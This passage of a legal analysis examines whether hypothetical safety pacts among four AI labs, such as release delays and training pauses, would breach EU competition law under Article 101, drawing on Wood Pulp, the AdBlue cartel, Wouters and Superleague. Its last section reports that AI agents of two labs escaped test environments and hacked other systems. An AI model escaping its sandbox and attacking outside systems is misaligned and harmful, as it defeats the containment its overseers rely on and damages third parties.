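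Unlike Intel in its appeal, the labs would dispute that they had one overall strategy. Four labs that want to reduce risks from AI share an objective, but that objective is not obviously to restrict competition. The Commission would need evidence that the pacts worked together to limit the race between the labs, such as minutes showing that the labs discussed using incident reports to check on one another's release plans.

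The information-sharing pact is the easiest to separate from the other pacts. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement predates Amodei's call for a slowdown by a year and a half, so labs evidently have reasons to share such information without any wider plan. If the hypothetical labs had likewise adopted their information-sharing pact first and added the others later, a court should probably assess it separately.

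The approach also helps the Commission less when the labs sign a single pact. The Commission can still consider together all the releases that the pact delays and all four labs' customers, which answers any argument that each delayed model is too small to matter on its own. But the approach cannot establish an effect that the pact as a whole does not have.

The table gives a verdict on each pact as if the labs had signed no other.

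| Pact | Foreseeable? | Immediate? | Substantial? | Qualified effects in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing pact | No, unless reports reveal launch plans | No clear effect on customers | No | No; fairly high confidence |
| Common-testing pact | Yes, if tests are likely to hold up releases | Yes, once a finished model has to wait | Probably not for a few weeks; possibly for months | Probably not; moderate confidence |
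| Release-delay pact | Yes, if the threshold is near current models | Yes, once a lab withholds a finished model | Yes, if leading models are missing for several months | Yes, on those conditions; fairly high confidence |
| Training-pause pact | Yes, especially if the labs announce it as a slowdown | Probably, though customers may lose nothing until after it ends | Probably, unless the labs quickly make up lost time | Probably; low confidence |

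## If EU law reaches the pact, does the pact break it?

In 1988 the European Court of Justice held that EU law applied to the wood pulp producers, but five years later they won most of the case. In the second *Wood Pulp* judgment, *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (European Court of Justice, 1993), the Court held that the Commission had not proved its main finding, that Canadian, American and Nordic producers had colluded on the prices they announced, and annulled it.

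Jurisdiction and infringement also depend on different facts. Implementing a pact in the EU is one way to establish jurisdiction, but the Court held in 1993 that a clause meant to restrict competition can infringe Article 101 even if the parties never carry it out. Four labs that sign a release-delay pact and then finish no model above the threshold may therefore have infringed Article 101, if the Commission has jurisdiction on another basis, such as the pact's probable effects. This section assumes that the Commission has jurisdiction over all four pacts.

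### When matching pledges become an agreement

The hypothetical labs signed their pacts, so they clearly made agreements. It is less clear whether real labs make an agreement when they exchange public pledges, as Anthropic and OpenAI did over outside evaluators.

The pulp producers had also announced their prices in public, which the Commission challenged on two theories. The first was that the system of quarterly announcements was itself the infringement, because it showed each producer what the others would charge. The Court disagreed, since a producer that announced a price could not be sure what its competitors would do next. The second theory was that the announcements were evidence of earlier, hidden contacts. The Court replied that parallel conduct proves collusion only if collusion is "the only plausible explanation" for it.

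The court-appointed experts found a more plausible explanation. Pulp made up 50% to 75% of the cost of paper, so after the Second World War paper makers had asked for early price announcements to help them plan. They bought from several producers and told each what the others were charging, so a new price could spread through the market in days or even hours. No producer had much reason to cut its price, since the others would have matched the cut and all would have earned less. The Commission also had telexes about contacts between producers, but the Court disregarded them because the Commission could not specify who had colluded with whom.

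By this standard, two labs that make the same pledge on the same day have not necessarily agreed on anything. OpenAI had its own reasons to match Anthropic, since its customers and staff might otherwise have asked why it was less open to inspection.

The comparison with pulp is limited because the producers were announcing prices to customers, whereas a chief executive who calls on other labs to slow down is mainly addressing competitors. It also matters whether a pledge is conditional. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did. Suppose it had instead promised to delay its next model if OpenAI and Google did the same, and both had replied that they would. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), known as the Horizontal Guidelines, companies make an agreement when they express a "concurrence of wills" to cooperate. These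 three would have done so without signing anything. Each would also know what the others were going to do, which a pulp producer could not learn from an announcement.

Acting in public is no defence. In 2016 the Commission accepted binding commitments from fourteen container shipping lines that had been announcing future price increases on their websites and in the press. It suspected the lines were using the announcements to test one another's intentions. The Commission closed the case without finding an infringement, so the case shows that public announcements can draw scrutiny but is not a precedent for treating them as unlawful.

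KEA's American members did less well in 1993 than the other producers. Because they had met to fix recommended export prices, the Court thought it self-evident that they had colluded on announced prices. It also held that requiring members to notify KEA's manager before departing from the recommended prices led them to exchange information about future conduct, which restricted competition. Labs that met to agree on recommended release dates, and promised only to warn one another before departing from them, would be in much the same position. The Commission would probably learn more from the minutes of the labs' private meetings than from their public posts.

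### Trade between member states

Article 101 applies only to agreements that can appreciably affect trade between member states. The European Commission presumes that an agreement between competitors, even one that fixes prices, cannot do so if together they have at most 5% of every affected EU market and at most €40 million in annual EU turnover from the products concerned.

The four labs could not rely on it. About 170,000 European subscribers paying €20 a month would put them over the turnover limit, and they account for most paid use of frontier models in the EU.

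Exceeding the thresholds removes the presumption but does not prove an effect on trade. In separate guidelines from 2004, the Commission said that if the parties to an agreement involving companies outside the EU aim to restrict competition inside the EU, an effect on trade between member states usually follows. If they have no such aim, the Commission must look more closely at whether the agreement could change cross-border business within the EU.

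The second *Wood Pulp* judgment shows that the closer look may require little. KEA's members argued that they only exported to the Community and that member states traded hardly any pulp with one another. The European Court of Justice answered that pulp was the raw material for paper, which member states did trade. It added that American producers supplied between 14.10% and 17.67% of the pulp consumed in the Community, which was not insignificant. An AI model is often a raw material for other products. If a Danish company builds one into accounting software that it sells in Germany, a delay to the model affects trade between Denmark and Germany. The release-delay and training-pause pacts would almost certainly meet this condition.

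### The carmakers who agreed not to clean better

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a cartel that concerned emissions technology rather than prices. Daimler, the third member, escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had held regular technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the carmakers agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so existed.

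This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, one of the restrictions listed in Article 101(1). The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction by object, but reduced the fines by 20% because this kind of case was new. The companies settled and admitted the infringement, so the EU courts did not review the reasoning.

The training-pause pact resembles this cartel in one important way, because each lab assures its closest rivals that it will not build a better product for six months, even though it could.

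But the carmakers had agreed not to compete on the quality that protected the public. Everyone who breathed the exhaust was worse off, and customers gained little beyond a smaller tank. Labs that pause training give up some competition on capability, and they would argue that they do so to protect the public more than the law requires. They would also probably announce the pause, whereas the carmakers kept their agreement secret.

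A small change to the pact's wording can remove this difference. Under the release-delay pact, the agreed safety standard is a minimum, so a lab can still win customers by exceeding it. If the labs also agreed that no lab would exceed the standard, or advertise its model as safer than the others', they would be doing what the carmakers did.

The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was lawful, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and discussions of quality standards for the liquid. Common tests for AI models look more like the standard filler neck than like the carmakers' promise not to clean exhaust better than the law required.

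### Do good intentions prevent a restriction by object?

The European Commission accepts in the Horizontal Guidelines that courts must interpret "restriction by object" strictly. It has to consider an agreement's content, its aims and its economic and legal context. It may rely on experience with similar agreements or infer the harm from the agreement's specific characteristics. It does not need to show a direct link to consumer prices, and it can condemn a kind of agreement it has not condemned before.

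The labs would stress their aims, but the Court of Justice held in *BIDS* (2008) that an agreement can have the object of restricting competition even if it also pursues legitimate objectives. In that case, Irish beef processors had planned to pay some of their competitors to leave the industry, which had far more slaughtering capacity than it needed. They argued that the plan would make a struggling industry more efficient.

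The labs have better arguments than the beef processors. The Commission's experience comes mostly from companies that limited output or innovation to protect their profits, whereas a lab that withholds a finished model gives up revenue. A training pause is more ambiguous because it also spares each lab the cost of its next large training run and the risk that a rival's run goes better.

The training-pause pact is probably a restriction by object, because it limits technical development directly and a lab cannot end the pause early by making its models safer. The release-delay pact is a closer case, because a lab that meets the standard may release its model at once. A court could still treat it as an agreement between competitors to keep products off the market.

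If a pact is not a restriction by object, the Commission must show that the pact has, or is likely to have, appreciable harmful effects on price, output, quality, variety or innovation. It would have to estimate what the labs would have released without the pact and when, and how far Mistral or the Chinese developers would have filled the gap left by the pact. It would not have to make these estimates at the jurisdiction stage.

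### From *Wouters* to *Superleague*

EU law has another way to take account of good aims. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch Bar had banned its members from forming partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that the rule restricted competition, but held that it did not infringe the treaty because the Bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of the profession. The Court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in *Meca-Medina* (2006), where two swimmers challenged their ban for doping.

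For a time, this line of cases looked promising for any agreement with a serious public purpose. A rule had to pursue a legitimate aim, be genuinely necessary for it and restrict competition no more than the aim required, and AI safety seems at least as legitimate an aim as fairness in competitive swimming.

*European Superleague Company* (2023) narrowed the *Wouters* doctrine. FIFA and UEFA, the governing bodies of world and European football, required their approval for new club competitions and threatened to sanction clubs and players who took part in unapproved ones. The Court of Justice held that *Wouters* cannot justify a restriction by object. Such a restriction can be justified only under Article 101(3), which has stricter conditions.

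The labs' defences therefore depend on how each pact is classified. If the training-pause pact is a restriction by object, the labs cannot rely on *Wouters*. They can still rely on it for the release-delay pact if that pact restricts competition only by effect, but they would have to show that the delay was necessary and no longer than safety required.

The labs would face another difficulty because the doctrine has developed around professional and sports bodies that make rules for their members. The Court has not expressly confined it to them, but four companies with billions of euros at stake would find it harder than such bodies to persuade a judge that they were regulating a profession and not dividing up a market. The labs might do better if the Frontier Model Forum adopted the rule, although the Forum has no legal responsibility for AI comparable to the Dutch Bar's responsibility for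 the legal profession.

In *Superleague*, FIFA and UEFA's approval rules restricted competition by object because they lacked transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria for approving football competitions. A release-delay pact would therefore be much easier to defend if evaluators independent of the labs applied a published standard than if a committee of rivals voted on whether a model was ready.

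### Sharing warnings and sharing tests

The information-sharing pact raises few problems if the labs keep to its terms. The Horizontal Guidelines' chapter on information exchange mainly covers commercially sensitive information, such as intended prices and plans for future products. A description of a jailbreak reveals neither. Reports on dangerous capabilities might reveal product plans, so the labs would be wise to send them only to safety staff who have no say in product launches.

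Some limits on the labs' freedom may be necessary for the exchange to work. Suppose they agree that nobody will publish a new jailbreak until all four have had two weeks to block it. Without that promise, one lab could publish the jailbreak before the others had blocked it, and attackers could use it against them. The European Commission calls this kind of restriction ancillary and accepts it if it is proportionate and the lawful cooperation would be impossible without it. The Commission does not accept a restriction that only makes the cooperation easier or more profitable.

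The common-testing pact is similar to an agreement on technical standards. According to the Commission's chapter on standards, such an agreement normally does not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part in setting the standard, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair terms. The pact fails the third condition because it binds all four labs. That does not make it unlawful, but its effects have to be examined.

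Those effects could well be good for competition. The evaluators publish their results, so a bank in Frankfurt can compare how well each model resists attack, and a lab with poor results has a reason to improve. The main danger is to outsiders. The pact could harm a European testing firm if the labs chose their evaluators without an open procedure, or Mistral if customers came to expect a test it was not allowed to take.

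Constantin observes that the EU's only soft safe harbour for standards agreed by competitors covers sustainability. It allows companies to bind themselves to a common standard if, among other things, they stay free to exceed it and competitors can join. They must also have a combined market share of at most 20%, or show that the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The Commission defines sustainability to include human rights and resilient infrastructure as well as the environment, and the labs could argue that it also includes AI safety. That argument is at least plausible for common testing, but it would be weak for a promise to withhold products.

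### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if the companies prove that it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3). The labs would need to show that the pact improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, that its restrictions are indispensable, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, and that it does not allow the labs to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

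The closest precedent for the release-delay pact is an agreement among washing machine manufacturers that held almost the whole European market. Through their trade association, CECED, they agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission found that the agreement restricted competition but exempted it. Buyers would recover the higher purchase price through lower electricity bills, and the Commission estimated that the environmental benefit to society was worth more than seven times the extra cost. AI companies with a common safety standard could make the same kind of argument, citing prevented attacks instead of saved electricity. But nobody can yet measure the danger of an AI model nearly as well as the manufacturers could measure a washing machine's electricity use.

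The labs would argue that the pact is indispensable because a lab that waits alone loses customers to one that does not. The Commission recognises this first-mover disadvantage in its chapter on sustainability. However, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model without waiting for anyone else, which could count against the labs. They could reply that a delay of several weeks is much shorter than a six-month pause, and that a lab may be able to bear a short delay only once. They would also have to explain why they needed to agree on a delay when common tests and published results might have put enough pressure on a careless lab.

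The fair-share condition poses a different problem because the agreement's benefits must at least compensate consumers for its harm. The European Commission defines consumers here as the parties' customers and later purchasers, but preventing a pandemic would benefit everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. Under the sustainability chapter, an agreement's benefits to society can count if the people who receive them largely overlap with the consumers it harms. That overlap is easier to show for AI than for many products because so many Europeans use chatbots.

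The labs would still have to put a value on a disaster that might never happen. Suppose that a pact costs 100 million Europeans the equivalent of €2 a month for six months, or €1.2 billion in total. The pact would break even if it lowered the probability of an incident costing them €1.2 trillion by 0.1 percentage points. The labs would have to prove that reduction, and experts disagree about its size by far more than a factor of ten. Tests that had found a specific weakness in a specific model might be enough, but general statements about dangerous AI would not.

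The labs could probably meet the fourth condition. They would still compete on the price, service and quality of the models already on sale, and developers outside the pact would compete with them. In the sustainability chapter, the Commission also accepts that companies may eliminate competition for a limited period if this does not affect competition afterwards. That helps the training-pause pact only if the labs can make up the lost time.

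One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objects that weighing safety benefits against lost competition is beyond the US agencies' remit, and that a Supreme Court decision arguably prevents it. Article 101(3), however, requires a similar assessment, within its four conditions. Labs therefore have a clearer way to defend a safety pact under EU law, though they carry the burden of proof.

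### Why Brussels has no waiver to give

Until 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an individual exemption, as the washing machine makers did, and only the Commission could grant one. Regulation 1/2003 abolished this system from 1 May 2004. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), which use the article's old number, an agreement that meets the four conditions is valid without any prior decision. An agreement that fails them is void, and no official can authorise it in advance.

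The labs would therefore have to assess their own pact and accept the risk of being wrong. They could ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter if the pact raised a new or unresolved question, which it surely would. In April 2020 the Commission wrote a comfort letter for drug makers who needed to coordinate supplies of hospital medicines during the COVID-19 pandemic. It revised its notice on informal guidance in 2022, and in July 2025 it issued letters on two projects, one involving port operators and electric equipment and the other involving carmakers and patent licences.

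The Commission will not normally fine companies for acting in good faith on a guidance letter, but it can change its mind, and the letter does not bind national courts. To get one, the labs would have to disclose a definite plan, because the Commission does not answer hypothetical questions. The Commission may also refuse if it would need to investigate the facts first, and it might well refuse for a training pause whose benefits depend on disputed forecasts.

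Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 allows a stronger assurance: the Commission can formally decide that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement if the EU public interest requires it, and national courts and authorities may not contradict that decision. But the Commission acts only on its own initiative, so companies cannot apply. It made no such decision in the regulation's first twenty years. A safety pact among the leading AI labs would be a reasonable case for the first one, although the Commission would then be endorsing a slowdown whose effects it could not easily predict.

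Reform is unlikely to bring exemptions back. The Commission sought evidence on revising the regulation in *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (European Commission, 2025) and held a workshop on the options in December 2025 (*Revision of Regulation 1/2003*, European Commission). *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (Noerr, 2026) summarises responses from 73 companies, law firms and others, mostly about the Commission's investigative powers, faster proceedings and interim measures. The summary does not mention a return to exemptions. According to *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (MLex, 2025), member states were not due to agree on the new rules before 2027. The Commission appears not to have published a proposal by early December 2026.

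Government encouragement does not waive the competition rules either. In the French beef case, farmers' and slaughterers' federations agreed on minimum prices during the 2001 BSE crisis with the agriculture minister's encouragement, and the General Court still found an infringement. The European Commission accepts that Article 101 does not apply when national law requires the conduct or leaves companies no room to compete. The effect of a US waiver or order is a separate question. Within the EU, legislation would protect the labs better than any letter, because a lab that delays a model to comply with the law does not need an agreement with its rivals.

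### Which pact carries the most risk?

The training-pause pact is the most likely to infringe Article 101, even though the Commission would find it harder to establish jurisdiction over it than over the release-delay pact. The labs could reduce the risk by linking the pause to a specific danger and ending it once they had dealt with that danger. The release-delay pact is the next most likely to infringe because it also removes products that customers want, but it has a built-in link to safety and a way for the delay to end. The labs would lose much of that advantage if they applied the delay to Europe alone, since they would have to explain why a model was safe enough for Americans but not for Europeans.

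The ranking assumes that the labs keep to each pact's terms. If they used an information-sharing pact to discuss launch dates, it would be riskier than a release-delay pact they kept to.

| Risk | Pact | Does it restrict competition? | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Training-pause pact | Probably, by object; moderate confidence | Article 101(3), with proof that the pause reduces a specific risk |
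| High | Release-delay pact | Probably, by object or by effect; moderate confidence | Article 101(3), on the model of the washing machine agreement; *Wouters* if the restriction is only by effect |
| Low to moderate | Common-testing pact | Probably not, if the tests are quick and open to other developers and evaluators; moderate confidence | Published results that help customers compare models |
| Lowest | Information-sharing pact | No, if the labs keep launch plans out of it; fairly high confidence | The labs share no commercially sensitive information |

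## What could stop the Commission from acting against companies based in the United States?

The Commission may never bring a case against a pact among US labs, even if the pact infringes Article 101. The most likely reason is that it would prefer to spend its time on other work. The US government could not prevent a case by approving the pact, and the EU's cooperation agreements with the United States would not rule out a case. Distance would make evidence harder to get, but the Commission has ways to collect a fine.

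### Permission from Washington

The American producers in *Wood Pulp* had their government's permission through KEA's exemption under the Webb-Pomerene Act. They argued that applying Article 85 to them harmed the US interest in promoting exports. They also said that under international law, when two states both have jurisdiction and their laws impose contradictory requirements on someone, each state must exercise its jurisdiction with moderation.

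The European Court of Justice did not decide whether this rule exists. In paragraph 20 of its 1988 judgment, it held that the rule would not have helped the producers, because the Act "merely exempts" export cartels and does not require anyone to form one. A producer that set its own prices would have obeyed both US and Community law. The Court added in paragraph 21 that the US authorities had raised no objection when the Commission consulted them.

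Some Canadian producers complained that the Commission had infringed Canada's sovereignty and breached comity, the respect that states show for one another's interests, by making lower fines conditional on promises about the producers' future conduct. The Court replied in paragraph 22 that this argument amounted to disputing the Community's jurisdiction, which it had already confirmed. This is a weak answer, because comity is a reason for a state not to use jurisdiction that it has.

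The General Court followed the same reasoning in paragraph 103 of *Gencor*. The South African Competition Board had no concerns about the platinum merger, but it had not required the companies to merge, so they could obey both authorities by staying separate.

The South African government also wrote to the Commission, five days before the Commission prohibited the merger. It said that it preferred to act against collusion when it occurred, suggested that two equally matched competitors might be better than one dominant company, and asked for time to discuss the matter. The General Court found that the government had not disputed the Community's jurisdiction in its letter. In paragraph 105 the court added that neither Gencor nor the government had shown, "beyond making mere statements of principle", how the merger would affect South Africa's vital economic interests. Detailed evidence of such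 harm from a government might therefore carry more weight, though the court did not say what difference it would make.

The waiver Amodei wanted would be the same kind of permission. According to Constantin, he wrote that governments need only permit the labs' safety discussions, not take part in them. A lab with a waiver could still obey EU law by staying out of the pact. An exemption passed by Congress would not change this. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt to pass such an exemption, which would have left the labs in the same position in Europe as KEA's members.

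The White House Accord gives the labs even less protection. It is voluntary, so a company could leave it without breaking US law, and President Trump's signature does not make it an order.

### How the US administration reacted

The labs may not get an antitrust waiver. On 15 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) called this the first public indication of the administration's view. Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that Trump would set the government's AI policy.

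Two days later a senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The administration's response then hardened, and it called the AI companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to make their market harder for competitors to enter. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. That goes well beyond what Amodei asked for in his essay.

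The US administration's reaction could make a European case easier. In *Wood Pulp*, the Court noted that the US authorities had not objected. An administration that has criticized an exemption as a way for companies to protect themselves from competition would find it awkward to object if the Commission investigated the same slowdown.

Neither *Wood Pulp* nor *Gencor* involved an agreement ordered by a foreign government. If the US government told each lab separately to withhold a model, much as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, there would be no agreement for Article 101 to prohibit. If it ordered the labs to make an agreement, they would face contradictory orders from the US and the EU, and the EU's courts would have to decide whether the rule about moderation exists.

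### The cooperation agreements

The EU and the United States have two agreements on enforcing competition law. Under the first, signed in 1991, the Commission must notify the US authorities of cases that may affect important US interests, and must try to take those interests into account at every stage. It should consider, among other things, where the conduct mainly took place, whether the companies meant to affect European customers, and how far a case would conflict with US law or stated US economic policy. A formal waiver would be relevant to whether a case conflicts with US law or policy.

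The second agreement, signed in 1998, allows the Commission to ask the US authorities to deal with anticompetitive conduct in the United States under US law. The Commission should normally suspend its own case if the US authorities can and will fix the problem, and either the harm in Europe is slight or the conduct is aimed mainly at the US market. A worldwide release-delay pact would not easily meet these conditions. A waiver would make suspension even less likely, because the US authorities could no longer act against the pact.

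Neither agreement removes the Commission's jurisdiction or obliges it to drop a case. In 1997, after the FTC had cleared Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas, the US government raised concerns about defence. The Commission took these into account but still required concessions from Boeing before approving the merger. In 2001 it prohibited General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, which the US Department of Justice had been willing to allow with conditions.

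### Getting evidence from California

The Commission can require a company to answer questions and hand over documents. If the company ignores a formal decision requiring this or gives misleading answers, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. Its inspectors have no power to search in San Francisco, but they can arrive unannounced at the Dublin office of the company's Irish subsidiary and copy the records there.

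Many of the important documents would probably be on American servers. The Commission faced a similar problem in 2024, when it inspected the Dutch and Polish subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for the mailboxes of employees whose data were in China. Nuctech asked the President of the General Court to suspend the inspection decision, and he refused. His order was an interim ruling and concerned foreign subsidies, not cartels. But it suggests that a lab could not refuse a request solely because its e-mails are stored in the United States.

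The Commission would need little investigation to prove the hypothetical pacts, since the labs signed written terms. An informal understanding would be much harder to prove. The Commission often learns about secret cartels from a member that reports them to avoid a fine, as Lufthansa and Daimler did. Labs that discussed release dates in private would each have a reason to be the first to report. This incentive disappears if the labs announce their pact, because the Commission's leniency programme is for secret cartels.

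The length of investigations may be a bigger obstacle than the companies' location. The Commission took about nine years to act on AMD's complaint against Intel. A six-month training pause would be over before an investigation had properly begun. The Commission could still fine the labs afterwards, normally within five years of the infringement ending.

To stop a pact while it was in force, the Commission would have to order interim measures. It would need to show that the pact appeared to be unlawful and threatened serious and irreparable damage to competition. It first used this power under Regulation 1/2003 in 2019, against Broadcom, an American chipmaker. The Commission could order AI labs to stop following the pact, but it could hardly order a lab to start a training run or to release a model that the lab's own engineers considered unsafe. Even after such an order, each lab might decide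 for its own reasons to keep waiting for a while.

### Fines for a product nobody sold

The Commission may fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year. Because this ceiling depends on turnover, a lab's losses do not lower it. Under its 2006 guidelines, the Commission starts with up to 30% of the company's annual sales in the EEA that relate directly or indirectly to the infringement, multiplied by the number of years the infringement lasted. For price-fixing, market-sharing and limits on output, it adds an "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of one year's related sales, however short the infringement was.

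Suppose that a lab sells €2 billion of access to its models in the EEA each year, has a worldwide turnover of €30 billion, and takes part in a six-month training pause. If the Commission uses a rate of 15%, the first part of the fine is €150 million (€2 billion × 15% × 0.5). An entry fee of 15% of the same sales adds €300 million, however long the pause lasts. The total of €450 million is far below the ceiling of €3 billion. The Commission might then reduce the fine because the case was new, as it did for the carmakers.

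The labs might object that a withheld model has no sales, so a fine based on its sales would be zero. The Commission has already dealt with similar problems by using sales the companies did make. It fined the carmakers on the basis of their sales of diesel cars that used AdBlue, although what their customers lost was cleaner exhaust. For Intel's naked restrictions, it based the 2023 fine on Intel's own processor sales.

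In calculating a fine for the release-delay and training-pause pacts, the Commission would probably count the labs' revenue from models already on sale. That seems reasonable, because subscribers normally get new models as part of their existing subscription and keep paying partly because they expect better ones. The courts would be unlikely to accept a figure of zero, since in *InnoLux* the Court of Justice objected to a method that would have understated the infringement.

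The Commission could fine even labs that had agreed to stay out of Europe. Its fining guidelines let it take each company's share of sales in a wider area, such as the world, and apply that share to total sales in the EEA. The Commission used this method to fine Toshiba for an agreement under which Japanese and European makers of power transformers kept out of each other's home markets.

The Commission can collect a fine by enforcing its decision through the national courts of any member state. If the decision names the Irish subsidiary along with its US parent, the Commission can recover the fine from the subsidiary's bank accounts and from the payments European customers owe it. US courts have traditionally refused to enforce foreign penalties, so a lab with no assets or customers in the EU could perhaps ignore the decision. The four hypothetical labs have too much business in Europe to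 ignore it comfortably.

### Void promises and damages claims

Article 101(2) makes a prohibited agreement void, even without a decision by the Commission. If one lab broke the release-delay pact and launched its model early, the others could not get a European court to stop it or award them compensation. Private arbitration would not avoid the problem, because the Court of Justice held in *Eco Swiss* (1999) that a national court must treat Article 101 as a matter of public policy when a party asks it to annul an arbitrator's award.

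Being void under EU law matters less for a pact whose members are all in California, because a US court might still enforce it if US law allowed it. It also makes little difference to a pact that is only "morally binding", because its members rely on reputation and the threat that everyone will start racing again to secure compliance.

Damages claims are a more serious risk. Customers can sue in national courts without waiting for the Commission, and if the Commission has already found an infringement, the court cannot contradict that finding. Under a 2014 directive, the court must presume that a cartel caused harm unless the companies prove otherwise. The subscriber in Germany whom the *Buist* plaintiffs left out of their class could therefore sue there if the alleged slowdown affected Europe. The claim would cover only the actual loss with interest, not treble damages.

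A claimant seeking damages might not have to sue a company in California. In *Sumal* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a cartel victim can sue a subsidiary for its parent's infringement if the two form a single undertaking and the subsidiary's business is linked to the cartel's product. A lab's Irish subsidiary that sells the models covered by the agreement fits that description well.

The amount of harm would be much harder to establish. Under the directive, courts presume that a cartel caused harm but not how much, and nobody knows what a subscriber who pays €20 a month lost by using a slightly weaker model for half a year. An association suing for millions of subscribers would have more money for expert evidence, but its experts would still have to estimate the value of a stronger model that does not exist.

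### Would the Commission want to act?

The Commission may reject a complaint if it thinks the case is not important enough for the EU as a whole, so its priorities affect which complaints it pursues. On 17 September 2026 its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, spoke about AI at Fordham University's antitrust conference in New York. In the extract the Commission published, she called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence" in keeping markets open, but said that it could come too late in digital markets, which also needed rules set in advance. She said a key focus of her enforcement was stopping large technology companies from using their existing dominance to gain power in AI.

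According to Law360's summary, her message was that competition in AI mitigates risk. Amodei argues nearly the opposite, that competition pushes labs to move too fast. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said two days earlier that competition already gives labs an incentive to build safely. If the Commission shares that view, labs that defend a slowdown under Article 101(3) will have to persuade it that less competition can make AI safer before they discuss how much safer.

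The day before, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had sounded more sympathetic to the labs. In her annual State of the Union speech, she said that the EU would bring the major labs together to discuss how public authorities could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". She gave no date and named no companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*).

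The two speeches are compatible because public authorities can slow AI development through regulation, without any agreement among competitors. But labs that attended such a meeting and then coordinated would quote von der Leyen in their defence. Official encouragement did not make the French beef federations' agreement lawful, but under the guidelines on fines, such encouragement is a reason for a lower fine. The labs could try to use Trump's support for the Accord in the same way.

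Since September the Commission appears to have made no public statement on whether labs may coordinate on safety. Its interest in AI markets has been in other issues. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), a survey of AI antitrust cases published on 1 December, describes how European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models, neutral between hardware makers after buying it. That inquiry fits Ribera's concern about dominance much better than a dispute over incident reports would.

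Fear of American retaliation could also influence which cases the Commission brings. Ribera has repeatedly said that it should not. In December 2025 she called it her duty to enforce competition law "even in times of weaponisation of trade". RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 she argued that the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries. The Commission has acted accordingly at least once, when it fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising technology. Trump then threatened a trade investigation. A case against a slowdown pact might provoke less anger in Washington, given the administration's view of such pacts. A case against the labs' meetings under the Accord would be far more delicate.

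According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations under the AI Act into Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. These would not be competition cases, because they would concern each company's own duties as a developer, which do not depend on any agreement between them.

Even if the Commission decides not to act against a safety pact, national competition authorities, such as Germany's Bundeskartellamt, can still apply Article 101, and so can any national court in which a customer sues.
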